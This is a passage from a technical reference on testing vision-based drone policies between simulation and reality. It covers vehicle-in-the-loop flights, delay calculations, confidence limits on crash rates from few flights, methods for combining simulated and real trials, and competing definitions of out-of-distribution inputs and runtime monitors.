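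The other version uses real obstacles. Motion capture tracks both the obstacles and the drone, and the renderer turns their positions into an image. For *Learning Vision-Based Agile Gap Traversal* (2026), Gerdpratoom, Sun and colleagues built a gate with 6 cm of clearance on each side. As the drone flew, its onboard computer drew the gate's outline as two forward cameras would see it. The drone flew through the gate at four tilt angles between 45 and 80 degrees, with an average top speed of 3.5 m/s. They acknowledge that rendering the outline leaves out the flaws of real perception. Farid and colleagues, at Princeton, also gave their drone depth images computed from tracked obstacles.

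With real obstacles, the drone can physically collide with them, and the test includes any disturbance of the air nearby. But the images are as clean as with virtual obstacles. Gerdpratoom and colleagues drew the outline by the same method in training and in flight, so their real flights could not reveal a difference between training images and camera images. Real obstacles can also lead to crashes that the policy didn't cause. If a marker on the gate slips, the image shows the opening in the wrong place, and the drone can hit the frame.

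### Three systems and their results

In *FlightGoggles*, Guerra, Tal and colleagues (2019) set out the approach that later systems follow. Aerodynamics, motor mechanics and battery chemistry are hard to simulate, so they flew a real drone and simulated only what its outward-looking sensors would detect. To make the images realistic, they used photographs of real objects to build 84 3D models for a virtual factory. The system can also add a person to the drone's images while that person moves around a different room in a motion-capture suit, so the drone can react to human movement without endangering anyone.

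One FlightGoggles set-up used motion capture only to render the images, and the drone estimated its position from those images and its real inertial sensors. Guerra and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a quadrotor flew through a window, first with its real camera and then with rendered images, with comparable estimation errors. This is good evidence that rendered images can replace real ones for that estimator under those conditions, but it doesn't extend to stereo depth cameras, whose typical errors badly degraded the performance of Yu and colleagues' policy.

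FlightGoggles can slow down simulated time when the graphics hardware is too slow, but with a real drone in flight, the renderer has to run in real time. *Flightmare* (Song, Naji and colleagues, 2020) rendered up to 230 images a second on a laptop, using small images and a simple garage scene. Agilicious uses Flightmare's renderer for its vehicle-in-the-loop tests. Foehn and colleagues report that rendering adds a delay of 13 milliseconds for images of 640 by 480 pixels and 22 milliseconds for full HD.

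E2E-Fly, Sun and colleagues' training and testing system, sends the policy 30 images a second by default, as colour, depth or labelled regions. The drone used for these flights weighs 470 g without its battery, costs about $280, and has no onboard computer that could break. The policy runs on a ground computer, which sends commands to the drone by radio. A separate drone for fully onboard flight weighs 750 g and costs about $630.

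The radio link makes the test drone slower to respond. Sun and colleagues measured a communication delay of about 90 milliseconds, compared with less than 30 milliseconds for onboard computing. They compensate by delaying commands in simulation by three control steps for the radio-controlled drone and two for the drone with onboard computing. A policy tuned for one drone is therefore not tuned for the other, so a successful test on the lighter drone is weaker evidence about the heavier one than it seems.

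*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, compares the stages directly. Its policy flies through gates while avoiding randomly placed obstacles, using a 64 by 64 pixel depth image. The group tested it on three courses in simulation, then in vehicle-in-the-loop flights with virtual gates and obstacles, and finally among real gates and obstacles with a real depth camera. It completed every lap in all three settings. The table gives lap times in seconds.

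| Course | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Real depth camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped | 3.4 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| 3D circle | 3.6 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| J-shaped | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.7 |

The vehicle-in-the-loop laps were 0.1 to 0.5 seconds slower than the simulated ones, which real physics and delay could explain. The laps with a real camera were slower still, but the researchers had also reduced the speed setting from over 10 m/s to 8 m/s for safety. That reduction is enough to account for most of the difference, so the lap times don't show how much the real camera slowed the drone. With the real camera, the drone succeeded on all nine flights, three on each course, but that result is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 70%.

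### How far the drone moves before it reacts

Suppose that a drone flies straight ahead at 5 m/s, and that 40 milliseconds pass between the moment an image depicts and the moment the policy issues its command. In that time the drone travels

5 m/s × 0.040 s = 0.20 m

The policy therefore acts on a view from 20 cm behind the drone's current position, so an obstacle that appears 2 m away is only 1.8 m away.

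The command then takes time to have an effect. Foehn and colleagues measured this delay by mounting a drone on a force sensor, commanding a sudden increase in thrust, and timing how long the force took to change. It took 35 milliseconds with their own flight-controller software, 40 milliseconds with the widely used Betaflight software, and more than 75 milliseconds when a ground computer sent the commands by radio. Nascivera and colleagues use a nominal command delay of 40 milliseconds in their simulator. Adding 40 milliseconds to the example brings the total before the thrust begins to change to 80 milliseconds, or 40 cm. With the radio link, the total is at least 115 milliseconds, or about 58 cm.

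Foehn and colleagues also measured the effect of the radio link in flight. They flew a course at up to 60 km/h with the same controller, running it first on the drone and then on the ground. The average position error rose from 0.385 m to 0.474 m.

An old image can be more misleading when the drone rotates than when it flies forward. Wu and colleagues' drone can turn at up to 6 radians a second, or about 14 degrees in 40 milliseconds. Its camera has a horizontal field of view of 82 degrees, so during a fast left or right turn the opening could move by about a sixth of the image's width before the policy responds.

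A vehicle-in-the-loop test includes the real delays in the motors and the command link, but it replaces the camera's delay with the renderer's. If rendering is faster than the real camera, the test is too easy. An engineer who has measured both delays can correct for this by delaying each rendered image by the difference. If the test relies on a radio link that the finished drone won't use, it may be too hard.

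### What the test covers and what it leaves out

The table applies to the usual arrangement, in which motion capture supplies the drone's state.

| Part of the gap | Covered | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics and motors | Real thrust, battery, vibration and drag | Outdoor wind; air disturbed by obstacles, if these are virtual |
| Delay | Command link, flight controller and motors | The real camera's own delay |
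| Sensor images | Almost nothing | Noise, missing depth readings, lighting, reflections |
| State estimation | Real inertial readings, if the policy uses them | Drift and sudden jumps in onboard position estimates |
| Surroundings | Any layout that someone has modelled | Objects that nobody thought to model |

A successful test shows that the policy can cope with the physics of this drone, at the speeds and in the manoeuvres tested. It gives no evidence that the policy can cope with real sensing, so it does not prove that the policy is ready for real surroundings.

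The errors from the omitted parts can easily be large enough to matter. In Agilicious, Foehn and colleagues compared two onboard position estimators with motion capture at speeds of 5 to 7 m/s. Typical errors were 11 to 15 cm for a commercial stereo camera with built-in software, and 13 to 22 cm for a single camera combined with inertial sensors. All are larger than the 6 cm clearance in Gerdpratoom and colleagues' gate flights, where motion capture located both the gate and the drone.

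In E2E-Fly, Sun and colleagues similarly found that policies given only the drone's state transferred to real flight without simulated noise in training, but that training without noise was not enough for tasks that depend on vision. A depth policy trained on clean images could therefore pass a vehicle-in-the-loop test, which also uses clean images, and still fail with a real camera.

The Agilicious renderer can make the test more demanding by adding sensor noise, motion blur and lens distortion to the images. This can expose a policy that depends on perfect images, but it can't show how the policy will respond to errors that engineers haven't modelled.

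### What the test is good for

The most obvious benefit is that the drone can misjudge an opening without hitting anything, because the opening is virtual. It can still hit the floor or the walls of the room if it loses control. Wu and colleagues used the test for this reason. To find out which kinds of randomization their policies needed, they had to fly policies that they expected to fail.

Their experiment also shows how to use the test to find the cause of a fault. They compared an expert policy, which received exact information about the drone and the opening, with an image policy, which learned to copy the expert using only images, tilt and other onboard readings. They left out parts of the randomization one at a time, including random pushes on the drone and variation in how it responds to commands. Leaving out any one part made little difference to the expert, but the image policy's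 success rate dropped significantly without the pushes or the varied response when the opening was tilted by 60 or 80 degrees. In some flights the drone drifted sideways into the long edge of the virtual frame, and in others it lost height and hit the short edge.

The images had no camera errors, so a bad camera could not have caused these failures. Wu and colleagues suggest that the image policy is more sensitive because it must infer its position and speed from earlier images and motion. If the real drone responds differently from the simulated one, the inference can go wrong. A mismatch in the physics can therefore look like a perception problem, and it would be very hard to tell the two apart in a flight with a real camera.

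Virtual scenes are also repeatable. An engineer can fly fifty times through the same forest to compare two policies, or through fifty different forests without rearranging the room. Guerra and colleagues point out that lighting and object placement strongly affect vision software but are hard to vary in reality. The drone's real path still has to fit inside the room, and Gerdpratoom and colleagues had an area of only 4 by 4 m, with 2 m of height.

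### What to fly next

It makes sense to replace one artificial part at a time, so that a new failure points to the latest change. E2E-Fly adds an easy check before the first flight by running the policy in a second simulator with different physics. A policy that fails there may rely on a quirk of its training simulator.

| Test | Physics | Images | Drone's state | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
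| Second simulator | Simulated | Computed | Exact | Different simulated physics |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Real | Computed | Motion capture | Motors, battery, airflow, command delay |
| Real sensor, tracked position | Real | Real | Motion capture | Sensor noise, missing readings, lighting |
| Everything onboard | Real | Real | Onboard estimate | Drift and errors in the estimate |

The flights with a real depth camera in the racing study by Sun and colleagues belong in the third row, because motion capture still supplied the drone's state. If a policy passes the vehicle-in-the-loop test but fails with the real camera at the same speed, the sensor images are the first thing to check. The researchers also lowered the speed for safety, which weakens this reasoning. Repeating the vehicle-in-the-loop flights at the lower speed would give a better comparison.

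Policies that don't use a position estimate can skip the third row. Wu and colleagues went directly from virtual openings to physical ones, using only onboard sensing. The drone got through 29 of 30 times when the opening was tilted sideways by 60 degrees or less, and 27 of 30 times at steeper angles. For these flights they lit up the frame so that simple software could detect it by colour.

They then tried an unlit frame against varied backgrounds, using a small network to find it in the camera image. The network sometimes missed part of the frame or mistook background objects for it. The drone still succeeded in most attempts from 2 to 4 m away, but it failed more often from farther away or at an angle, where the network made more mistakes. The policy was the same in both sets of flights, so the flights with the lit frame had missed this weakness. Testing with a real sensor in an easy setting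 can miss part of the gap between simulation and reality, just as testing on rendered images does.

*Performance-Guided Refinement for Visual Aerial Navigation using Editable Gaussian Splatting* (2025) describes a policy trained to fly through gates in simulated scenes built from photographs, then tested on real courses arranged to match the simulated ones. The policy flew on real camera images, and motion capture only recorded the flights. It succeeded at least 93% of the time on every course, slightly less often than in simulation. The two main causes of failure were a slow control loop and a ladder in the background, which the vision network mistook for a gate. The loop ran only eight times a second, so a drone flying at 5 m/s would travel more than 60 cm between commands.

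## Measuring the remaining gap with few flights

A policy that flies well with real sensors still performs somewhat differently than it did in the simulator. Measuring that difference requires real flights, and each one takes time and risks the drone, so most teams make a few dozen at most. Ten or twenty flights can be enough to measure how much closer the real drone comes to obstacles than the simulated one, but they are too few to show that it rarely crashes.

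### What to record on each flight

An engineer should log the same quantities in simulation and in real flight: whether the drone reached its goal, whether it hit anything, its smallest distance from any obstacle (the clearance), its deviation from the intended path or speed (the tracking error), and the time it took. Each quantity needs an exact definition that is the same in both settings, because the definition can change the result. Tan and colleagues count a flight as a success if the drone comes within 0.2 m of the goal, and as a collision if its centre of mass enters an obstacle. By that definition, a drone that clips a pillar with a propeller hasn't collided. In 10,240 simulated flights, their policy always reached the goal and collided in 0.44% of flights, but in one flight out of twenty the clearance was 1.8 cm or less. These figures describe physical safety only if the policy treats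 each obstacle as wider than it is, by at least the drone's radius.

A summary of a whole flight also needs to reflect its most dangerous moments. Tan and colleagues gave each moment of a flight a cost that rises as the drone nears an obstacle, then compared ways of combining these costs. A summary dominated by the worst moments separated colliding flights from clean ones with a score of 0.998, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Adding up the costs scored only 0.697, since a long flight at a moderate distance from obstacles can reach the same total as a short one that ends in a collision.

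Graded measurements expose a gap better than yes-or-no outcomes, which give little information per flight. The gate flights in *Performance-Guided Refinement for Visual Aerial Navigation using Editable Gaussian Splatting* are an example, since the real courses matched those in its simulator, FalconGym 2.0. The drone flew each course from ten starting positions, and a pass through a gate counted as a success if it came within 30 cm of the centre. The researchers also flew a conventional controller that got exact positions from motion capture.

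| Course and controller | Success, simulated | Success, real | Distance from gate centre, simulated | Distance from gate centre, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn, camera policy | 100% | 96.7% | 9.5 cm | 17.7 cm |
| Left turn, exact positions | 100% | 100% | 5.8 cm | 11.6 cm |
| Random, camera policy | 100% | 100% | 9.5 cm | 17.1 cm |
| Random, exact positions | 100% | 100% | 5.7 cm | 5.9 cm |

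The success rates barely differ between simulation and reality, but the camera policy's distance from the gate centre nearly doubled in real flight. On the left-turn course, the conventional controller's error also doubled, so much of the gap there probably comes from the physics rather than the images. On the random course, the conventional controller flew as accurately as in simulation, which suggests that the gap there comes from vision and the slow control loop that came with it.

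On a course with a moving gate, the camera policy's error was smaller in reality (12.7 cm) than in simulation (20.7 cm). The two errors are not directly comparable, because for safety the real drone only followed the gate sideways and never flew through it.

### Copying the real layouts into the simulator

With few flights, differences in layout difficulty can hide a gap or create the appearance of one. If the simulated layouts happen to be open and the real ones narrow, the real drone will fly closer to obstacles even if the simulator is perfect. Copying each real layout, start and goal into the simulator fixes this, because each real flight can then be compared with its simulated counterpart.

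Suppose that clearance varies from layout to layout with a standard deviation of 20 cm, in simulation and in reality, and that the correlation between paired flights is 0.9. The standard deviation of the difference within a pair is then

20 × √(2 × (1 − 0.9)) = 8.9 cm

The average difference over ten pairs has a standard error of 8.9 / √10 = 2.8 cm. Without pairing, the ten real flights contribute a standard error of 20 / √10 = 6.3 cm, however many simulated flights the engineer adds. The engineer would probably detect a true gap of 6 cm with pairs and miss it without them.

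In *ASTER*, Cao, Zhou and Li (2026) flew the same tracks in simulation and in reality. Their 315 g quadrotor carried a 35 g weight on a cable and flew loops that turned it upside down. Motion capture supplied the state, and the policy transferred zero-shot.

| Track | Time, simulated | Time, real | Top speed, simulated | Top speed, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One loop | 0.98 s | 1.34 s | 3.83 m/s | 4.01 m/s |
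| Two loops | 2.87 s | 3.14 s | 7.05 m/s | 6.63 m/s |

The single loop took 37% longer in real flight than in simulation, though Cao and colleagues call the differences in time slight. They take the smaller discrepancy on two loops as a sign of consistency over longer flights. But the real drone lost a similar amount of time on both tracks (0.36 and 0.27 seconds), which would also fit a slow start that matters less as the flight gets longer. The top speeds agree within 6%, so an engineer who logged only speed would have missed most of the gap. One value per track is not enough to separate the gap from ordinary variation between flights.

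### What a second simulator adds

Before the first real flight, the policy can be run in a second simulator, which works best if other people wrote that simulator. Molchanov and colleagues trained in their own simulator, then tested the policies in Gazebo, an open-source robot simulator with a separate physics engine and, through an add-on, a more detailed model of the rotors. This also checked their own physics code and let them try the policies on drone models they had no hardware for. Sun and colleagues keep the control code identical in both simulators, so any change in behaviour must come from the simulators.

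Tan and colleagues took both steps. Their training simulator assumes that the drone reaches any commanded rotation rate within one step of 0.03 seconds. They compared 100 trajectories in that simulator and in Gazebo, where PX4, a widely used open-source flight controller, had to produce the rotation. They then flew a tenth of these cases on a real quadrotor, which got its state from Vicon motion capture and its inertial sensors. In the table, the safety cost is the summary dominated by the worst moments, and the deepest incursion is how far the drone's centre went inside an obstacle.

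| Measure | Training simulator | Gazebo with PX4 | Real drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Cost for missing the intended velocity | 0.068 | 0.077 | 0.096 |
| Safety cost | 0.669 | 0.863 | 0.836 |
| Deepest incursion, mean | 0.1 mm | 18.8 mm | none |

Gazebo came much closer than the training simulator to the real drone's safety cost, but it showed only about a third of the eventual increase in velocity. The simulator averages cover all 100 cases and the real-flight averages cover only ten, so part of the difference may come from which cases the researchers flew. Averaging the simulator results over the same ten cases would have made a cleaner comparison.

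The worst incursion in Gazebo was 97.1 mm. Tan and colleagues suggest allowing for it by enlarging the obstacles during training. Their final test gives some idea of whether such a margin would be enough. The real drone flew a continuous circuit of 12 legs around four cylinders, with gaps as narrow as 1.01 m, compared with at least 1.4 m in training. It reached all 12 goals. Eleven legs were free of collision, and on the other the drone intruded up to 8 cm into an obstacle, which a 10 cm margin would have covered.

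Agreement between two simulators is weaker evidence than disagreement, because both can produce the same wrong result if neither models battery voltage sag or airflow reflected off walls.

### How few crashes a few flights can rule out

Suppose that a drone crashes on a fraction p of its flights, and that the flights are independent. The chance of n flights in a row without a crash is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the crash rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

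(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a policy completes n flights without a crash, the 95% upper limit on its crash rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If the true rate were higher than this limit, n flights without a crash would happen less than one time in twenty. For 20 flights, 0.05^(1/20) is 0.861, so the limit is about 14%. For larger n, the limit is approximately 3/n.

If there was one crash, the calculation adds the chance of exactly one crash to the chance of none:

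(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05

This equation needs a computer or some trial and error. For one failure in 12 flights it gives about 34%.

| Flights | Upper limit, no crash | Upper limit, one crash |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 12 | 22% | 34% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 59 | 5% | 8% |
| 299 | 1% | 1.6% |

Tan and colleagues' ten collision-free flights are therefore compatible with a collision rate of one in four flights, and Lee and colleagues' 20 collision-free flights with a rate of one in seven.

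Even these limits are too optimistic if the flights aren't independent. The 12 legs in the study by Tan and colleagues belonged to one continuous flight around the same four obstacles, so a single badly placed cylinder could affect several of them. FalconGym 2.0 reports success at 69 of 70 gates, which gives a limit of 6.6% per gate if the gates are treated as independent trials. But ten of the 70 come from the moving gate that the drone never flew through, and the other 60 come from 20 flights through three gates each. One of those 20 flights missed a gate, so the limit is 22% per flight. Similarly, if an engineer makes ten flights in each of ten buildings, and the building largely decides the outcome, the 100 flights give little more information than ten independent flights would.

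The limit also applies only to conditions like those of the test. Twenty flights on calm days don't measure how the policy performs in wind, and the formula doesn't correct for this. The limit is valid only if the policy stays the same throughout the test, so if the drone crashes on its eighth flight and the engineers retrain it, the count starts again from zero.

Researchers use the same formula inside simulators, where flights are plentiful. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, draw random starting states and disturbances for a simulated quadrotor and stop after enough runs without a violation. They add any case that breaks a safety rule to the training set and resume training. Showing with 99% confidence that violations occur in at most 1% of cases takes 459 runs without a violation. The guarantee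 covers the cases that the simulator can generate, so how well it applies to real flight depends on how well those cases represent real flight.

The formula works for measurements as well as crashes. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) applies it to the worst safety value in N random runs. For the 100 Gazebo flights, it gives 95% confidence that at most 3% of further flights in Gazebo would exceed the 97.1 mm incursion. The method also tries to make the result apply to hardware by measuring the difference between simulator and robot and adding that uncertainty to the simulator before the test.

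Most published hardware tests are too small to support a claim of safety. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) note in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that most robotics studies report about 20 to 40 real trials. If none of the flights crash, 20 flights show with 95% confidence that the crash rate is below about 14%, and 40 flights show that it is below about 7%. An inspection drone that makes ten flights a day and crashes on 7% of them would crash about five times a week. Showing that the crash rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 flights without a crash. The small tests do show that a policy can fly in reality, which is usually all they are meant to show.

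### Combining simulated and real flights

Simulated flights can't simply join the count, because simulators tend to be too kind. *DreamFAR* (2026) describes a simulator for robot arms and compares it with the real robot, using 32 attempts in each for every combination of policy and task. The average scores correlated at 0.71, but the simulated ones tended to be higher. Badithela and colleagues correct for this kind of bias with a method called SureSim, which needs only a small number of paired trials. For a drone, it would go as follows:

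1. Draw a large number of layouts at random from the conditions that matter, and fly the policy through all of them in simulation.
2. Pick a few of these layouts at random, build them, and fly the real drone through them.
3. For each layout that the drone flew both ways, subtract the simulated score from the real one.
4. Add the average of these differences to the average simulated score of the remaining layouts.

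Suppose each flight is scored from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), and the average score over 1,000 simulated layouts is 0.06. On 20 further layouts, each flown both in reality and in simulation, the average is 0.15 in reality and 0.08 in simulation. The correction is 0.15 − 0.08 = 0.07, so the estimated real average is 0.06 + 0.07 = 0.13. This is lower than the 0.15 from the real flights alone because the 20 layouts were slightly harder than usual in simulation.

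The uncertainty now depends on how much the differences vary, not on how much the real scores vary. If real and simulated scores have the same spread, the differences vary less than the real scores only when the correlation between paired trials is above 0.5. The results of Badithela and colleagues fit this rule. They tested robot arms that pick up objects, using 60 paired trials and hundreds or thousands of extra simulated ones. Their method, SureSim, matched the precision of real trials alone with over 25% fewer real trials when the correlation was 0.72, and about 20% fewer when it was 0.59. It saved none when the correlation was near zero. Adding more simulated trials soon stopped helping because the uncertainty in the correction remained.

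To raise the correlation, they gave the policy the same random seed in simulated and real runs, and averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different starting positions for each real one. Tan and colleagues already have the kind of data this method needs, because they ran 100 cases in Gazebo and repeated ten of them in real flight, but ten pairs would give a very uncertain correction.

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) describes a method that does not need pairs. The method opens an imaginary betting account, with a starting balance of 1, for every possible value of the true average score. Before each real trial, it chooses whether to bet from each account that the result will be above or below that account's value. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance that the balance ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The method therefore discards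 any value whose account reaches 20, and the remaining values form a 95% interval. An engineer can check this interval after every flight and stop at any time without invalidating it, which is not true of many ordinary intervals.

The simulators' predictions only set the size of each bet, and simulators that predicted earlier results well get more influence over later bets. Poor simulators widen the interval, but the guarantee still holds. In tests on a humanoid, a four-legged robot, a wheeled robot with an arm, and artificial data, the intervals were about 52% narrower than those of the other methods Chen and Weng tested. They were about 32% narrower with up to 30 trials and only 10% narrower with up to ten, and few drone studies have more than ten trials.

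None of this lowers the upper limit on the crash rate after a clean record. Suppose that a drone crashes on 5% of its real flights because it doesn't see glass, and that the simulator contains no glass. All its simulated flights will be clean, and there is a 0.95^20, or 36%, chance that 20 real flights will be clean too, giving the same data as a drone that never crashes. A method that works with any simulator has to allow for this possibility, so its 95% upper limit after 20 clean flights can't be lower than 14%. The betting method gives the same limit. Its largest permitted bet against a crash rate p multiplies the account by 1 / (1 − p) after each clean flight, and it takes 20 such flights to rule out a rate of 14%.

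Going below that limit requires an assumption about the simulator. Chen and Weng describe a method by Vincent and colleagues that assumes a maximum difference between simulated and real performance. If the real crash rate is at most two percentage points higher than the simulated one, thousands of crash-free simulated flights lower the limit to just over 2%. The result is only as reliable as the assumption, and 20 real flights are too few to check it.

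The simulator can also help to choose which real flights to make. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) describes this approach, in which testers favour the conditions that matter most to the result and then correct for that choice. Suppose nearly all simulated crashes happen in narrow corridors, which will make up 10% of the drone's later flights. Twenty real flights in such corridors without a crash put an upper bound of 14% on the crash rate there, so corridors can add at most 1.4 percentage points to the overall rate. The crash estimate for the other 90% of flights still relies on simulation, but a few real flights in open spaces would at least expose a common failure that the simulator lacks.

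## Deciding which shifts should count as out of distribution

Suppose a policy has made twenty real flights without a crash, but the drone passed obstacles a few centimetres closer than it did in the simulator. These measurements don't settle whether real flight is out of distribution (OOD) for that policy, because researchers use the term in at least three ways, which can give different answers about the same flight.

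### Three meanings

Machine-learning researchers usually call an input out of distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the model's training data. A monitor based on this definition compares each new sensor reading with the training readings and raises an alarm when the difference is too large. The label doesn't depend on the model, so two policies trained on the same images have the same OOD inputs, even if one works on far stranger images than the other.

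If "out of distribution" means unlike the training data, it has no obvious boundary. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* by brightening photographs in steps. An image classifier labels 93.7% of the originals correctly, then 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as the brightness rises. At some point the photographs stop resembling the training data, but the definition gives no way to choose that point.

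Farid and colleagues define OOD by results. In the notation from the start of this reference, conditions drawn from D′ are OOD for a policy π if

C_D′(π) > C_D(π)

and within distribution (WD) if the expected cost is the same or lower. An easier place is therefore WD, however odd it looks. The label belongs to a combination of policy, place and cost function, so a different cost function can change the answer. It also describes a whole distribution of flights. A single crash can't be OOD in this sense, because it may just be bad luck.

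Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor should look for the model's errors directly. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs x for which

f(x) = Ω(x)

where f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) is the correct one. Any other input is out of model scope. For a drone, that could be a depth image that makes the policy choose a manoeuvre into a pillar. Retraining the network changes its scope even if the training data stay the same. A perfect monitor of this kind would need the correct answer for every input, and anyone who had that wouldn't need the model. Engineers can only approximate the scope, but with labelled test data they can measure how good the approximation is.

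### How often the meanings disagree

Guérin and colleagues tested whether detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs is a good substitute for detecting a network's errors. They used two network designs and 27 test sets that each mixed ordinary test images with OOD images. The OOD images showed objects the network had never learned, were brighter, blurrier or coarser than the originals, or contained small changes designed to fool the network.

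A perfect OOD detector, simulated using the known source of each image, typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors on the test sets with unfamiliar objects, because those errors occurred on ordinary images. On the altered images, it missed a larger share and also rejected many images that the network had labelled correctly. Better OOD detection can't fix this, because the simulated detector already separated OOD images from ordinary ones without error.

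Six real monitors also ranked differently on finding OOD images than on finding errors. In a separate test, one of them caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, with nearly the same precision, when it was built only from training images that the network had classified correctly. For a drone, this suggests leaving simulated crashes out of the data that represent normal flight.

These results come from image classifiers, where each image has one correct label. A flying policy often has several acceptable commands. For example, a drone can pass a pillar on either side. A slightly wrong command may also be harmless if the next one corrects it.

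### Judging the whole drone

*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma et al., 2022) argues that engineers should judge OOD inputs by their effect on the whole robot. In one example, a drone delivering packages in a city may encounter two inputs outside its vision model's scope. If the model misses an unfamiliar species of bird far away, a collision is unlikely. If it misses a nearby tree at high speed, even in a single image, the drone may crash, so the second input warrants more alarm.

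They also distinguish whether conditions have changed since training from whether a particular model is competent on a particular input, two questions that people tend to merge under the name OOD. A model can fail on a rare input even when conditions haven't changed, because its training data contained too few examples like it.

Lasting changes are more serious than occasional errors. A drone's vision system trained on daytime images will perform worse throughout a night flight. Averages over independent inputs hide this, because images from the same flight are similar and their errors tend to occur together.

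A definition of out of distribution that produces many needless alarms can make flying more dangerous as well as less useful. Unlike a classifier, which can decline to answer, a drone in the air has to do something when an alarm goes off. Even landing, the obvious response, could bring it down on a busy road, as Sinha and colleagues point out.

### Three checks on a landing system

Work on camera-based landing for aircraft allows a direct comparison. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, placed three checks around a network that finds the runway in an image:

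- The operating-limits check compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the conditions that the designers intended.
- The unusual-image check looks at simple properties such as brightness and rejects images with extreme values.
- The model-scope check reads the network's internal signals after it has processed the image and looks for signs of an error.

The network was wrong on about 20% of 2,212 test images. The table gives percentages calculated from the results.

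| Check | Images rejected | Errors caught | Rejected images that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | 21% | 23% | 22% |
| Unusual image | 19% | 20% | 21% |
| Model scope | 11% | 20% | 38% |
| All three | 41% | 48% | 24% |

Rejecting images at random would give about 20% in the last column, so the first two checks did little better than chance on these images. The model-scope check caught about as many errors as either of them while rejecting half as many images. The combination caught nearly half the errors, but 31% of all images were ones it rejected even though the network had handled them correctly. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

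The ranking reversed when Dario and colleagues degraded the images. With mild random noise, the network was wrong on 32% of images. The unusual-image check caught all these errors, but only by rejecting 99.8% of the images. The model-scope check caught about one error in eight, probably because noise that confuses the network also disturbs the internal signals the check relies on. Checks for unusual inputs therefore seem most useful against large changes, while checks on the model seem most useful for catching errors in ordinary conditions. The network had learned only from synthetic images, so they left out the real footage, and the experiment therefore doesn't test the step from simulation to reality.

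Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, use "out of model scope" in another sense. They split the internal signals of a runway-finding network into 512 features. Features that appear about equally often in images from four visually different sources count as content, such as runway edges, and the rest count as style, such as the colours typical of one simulator. An input is out of model scope when too few of the features that the network needs are present. A monitor using only 34 features scored 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But it was tested on separating images with a runway in view from images without one, so the score doesn't measure how well it would catch errors when the runway is visible.

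The distinction between content and style could help predict which shifts are harmless, because a policy that depends mostly on content should tolerate a change of style. The evidence so far is mixed. The network placed 82% of its weight on content and had a median error of 1.9 pixels on test images. A second version, which started without pretraining, placed 80% of its weight on content, but its median error was 3.2 pixels.

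### What the European regulator asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2024) has published guidance on machine learning for systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It leaves more autonomous systems, probably including drones that navigate without supervision, to a later document. EASA describes the text as a first set of usable objectives and not yet definitive guidance.

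The guidance relies on the operational design domain (ODD), which is EASA's name for operating limits. The ODD lists the conditions for which the designers built the machine-learning component, such as places, weather and times of day. EASA asks applicants to design a system that can monitor whether

- its inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution,
- its outputs stay within the specified performance boundaries, and
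- its confidence in those outputs stays at the specified level.

The system's makers should also have it record the results, so that people can investigate an accident or notice gradual changes during service. EASA's examples include inputs drifting away from the original assumptions about the ODD.

The phrase "range and distribution" makes the first objective stricter than a list of limits. Suppose the ODD allows wind up to 5 m/s, but nearly all the tests took place below 2 m/s. A drone that flies every day in 4.5 m/s wind is within the allowed range but far from the distribution of wind speeds in the tests.

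Under this approach, the applicant sets the limits of the ODD and can include real corridors even though the policy learned in a simulator. But EASA ties those limits to conditions in which performance "is guaranteed", so the applicant needs evidence that the policy works in those corridors. *Verifiable ODD Coverage in AI-Based Systems*, a 2026 paper on the same guidance, adds that applicants must show complete coverage of the ODD, without critical gaps.

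EASA also says that an approved function may need a new approval when it moves to a new place, such as another airport. EASA expects new data and renewed verification even though the task is the same. By analogy, a policy that has flown well in one warehouse would need more evidence before it flies in a different kind of building.

The rules are still developing. In 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the consultation was open to both manned and unmanned aviation.

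### Four cases

The table applies the three meanings to four changes that a drone might meet.

| Change | Unlike the training data | Higher expected cost | Out of model scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wall colour | Yes for a colour camera, barely for a depth camera | Only if the drone flies worse | Only images that lead to a wrong command |
| Fewer obstacles | Yes over many flights, often not in one image | No, if the drone flies at least as well | Probably few images |
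| Wind that the camera can't see | No, judging by the images | Yes, if the wind is strong enough | No clear answer |
| Simulator to hardware | Yes with a real camera, barely with synthetic images | Depends on the policy | Varies from image to image |

A new wall colour is a shift that can be visible but harmless. If the policy ignores colour, Farid and colleagues do not want an alarm, but a monitor that compares colour images with the training images could raise one on every flight in the repainted building.

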